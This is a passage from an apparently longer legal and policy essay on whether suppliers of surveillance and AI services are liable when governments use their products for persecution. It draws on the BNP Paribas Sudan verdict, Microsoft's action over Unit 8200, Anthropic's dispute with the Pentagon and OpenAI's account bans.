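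A separate French investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity matters more for surveillance suppliers. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that people are accomplices if they know that others are committing or about to commit such crimes and help them, even if they don't share the criminals' aims and act to keep a business going. Under that rule, a host that kept the example state's system running for a monthly fee could not defend itself by saying that its motive was commercial.

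### BNP Paribas and Sudan

On 17 October 2025 a federal jury in New York ordered BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, to pay $20.75 million to three Sudanese refugees. The refugees said the bank had given Omar al-Bashir's government access to dollars, despite American sanctions, while government forces were killing, raping and expelling civilians. The bank had already pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking sanctions on Sudan and other countries, and paid almost $9 billion. It called the verdict clearly wrong and said it would appeal.

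The court applied Swiss law, which makes accomplices liable for damage, because the bank had handled much of the business in Geneva. The refugees had not relied on the Alien Tort Statute, so the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Cisco case does not settle their claims. Plaintiffs may still get a jury trial in the United States if they can connect a supplier's work to a country whose ordinary law makes accomplices liable.

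The New York verdict against the bank is surprising because a bank that finances a whole government is further from any particular crime than a company that builds a tool for finding victims. After the Second World War, a Nuremberg tribunal convicted the banker Karl Rasche of plunder and SS membership but cleared him on the charge over his bank's loans to SS enterprises. If the New York verdict survives the appeal, suppliers of surveillance technology will find it harder to argue that their help was too remote.

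| Case | Goods or service | Alleged knowledge | Forum | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch, 1946 | Zyklon B for SS camps | Reports and remarks about gassing people | British military court, Hamburg | Two death sentences, one acquittal | Knowledge of the use, and a say over deliveries |
| IBM and Ford | Computers and vehicles for South Africa | Public knowledge of apartheid, software made for identity documents | US federal courts | Dismissed in 2015 | Conduct abroad (Ford), no sufficient claim of purpose (IBM) |
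| Cisco | Network design, software and training for Chinese police | Sales slides, shareholder resolutions, official reports | US federal courts | Dismissal ordered in 2026 | No right to sue |
| Amesys | Internet interception for Libya | Sale to a government known for torture | French investigating judges | Charge upheld in 2022 | Enough evidence to continue |
| Nexa | Internet interception for Egypt | Sale to a government accused of torture and disappearances | French investigating judges | Charge cancelled in 2022 | Not enough evidence for a formal charge |
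| Lafarge | Payments to armed groups in Syria | Direct dealings with Islamic State | Paris criminal court | Convicted in 2026 | Knowing payments for profit |
| BNP Paribas | Dollar banking for Sudan | Sanctions and reports of atrocities | Federal jury, New York | $20.75 million in damages in 2025 | Accomplice liability under Swiss law |

None of these cases involved AI, and no court has convicted a company for selling surveillance technology to a government that used it to persecute people. The outcomes depended as much on where the cases were brought as on the facts. The allegations against Cisco were more specific than those against BNP Paribas, but only the case against BNP Paribas went to trial.

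### Limits that suppliers set themselves

Some technology companies have acted without a court order. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was keeping its archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued to work with the ministry in other areas, including cybersecurity.

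The withdrawal shows that a host has leverage over a customer, but that the customer can escape it quickly. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. A customer that has copies of its data and another company willing to host it may face a shorter interruption than the 30 days assumed for the example state.

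Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract, not a discovery of abuse. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

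The Pentagon argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. The second point has some force, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. The first is weaker because, as Amodei pointed out, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. A lawful-use clause would permit this. Anthropic's exclusion protects only Americans, so it would not have prevented surveillance like Unit 8200's.

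OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, so the government lost one supplier and gained another within hours. OpenAI had also asked for limits and said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance. After criticism, it strengthened the wording.

OpenAI has also banned individual accounts, including that of the user who wanted a tool to track "high-risk" Uyghurs. In February 2025 it announced that it had removed accounts whose users had ChatGPT edit code and sales material for a system to watch social media for protests against China in Western countries. The system appeared to run on an open model from Meta, which OpenAI could not switch off, so the ban ended only the help with programming.

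### Whether monitoring gives a supplier knowledge

A company that sells a server knows who bought it, and may know why if its salespeople asked. After the sale, it learns little about how the server is used unless it also maintains it. The case against Cisco therefore relied heavily on presentations, training and updates.

A cloud host sees somewhat more. If the example state's minority sends 40 million one-kilobyte messages a day, the state stores about 15 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive and would not attract attention. Recorded speech takes up far more space, and the Guardian put Unit 8200's archive in the Netherlands at about 8,000 terabytes. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, such as the amount of storage used, and had not read the customer's files.

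Unlike Tesch's firm and Cisco, the provider of a hosted language model receives a plain statement of its customer's aims with every use of the product, because the customer must tell the model what to look for. If the example state sends every message to such a model, the provider receives 40 million requests a day to check whether the writer prays or criticises the government. An employee who read a single request would understand the purpose of the system.

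Receiving the requests does not by itself give a supplier knowledge in the legal sense, because a court normally needs proof of what particular people knew. If an automatic filter raises an alert and a reviewer reads it, that reviewer knows, and so do the managers who receive the report. If nobody reads the alerts, a prosecutor has to prove that managers deliberately avoided the truth. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Four months later, it confirmed part of the Guardian's account from its own records.

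General awareness that a customer is doing harm may not be enough to make a supplier liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting the group's material. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, but they had treated it like any other user and had no special link to the attack. A model provider that reads an instruction to find praying members of a minority, and keeps answering, has much more specific knowledge and helps select the people targeted.

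Governments can hide their purposes from a supplier. An official could have one account translate messages, another summarise them and a third sort "complaints", so that no single request reveals the whole system. A government can also run an open model on its own computers, or require a supplier to install its model on a classified network where few of the supplier's staff can see the requests. A supplier is most likely to face this last demand from its own government, which is also the customer best able to punish a refusal.

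Unless courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, a knowledge test gives companies a reason not to investigate, because their findings can be used as evidence against them. Courts have some basis for treating it that way, since the Ninth Circuit accepted that a court may infer knowledge when abuses are widely reported.
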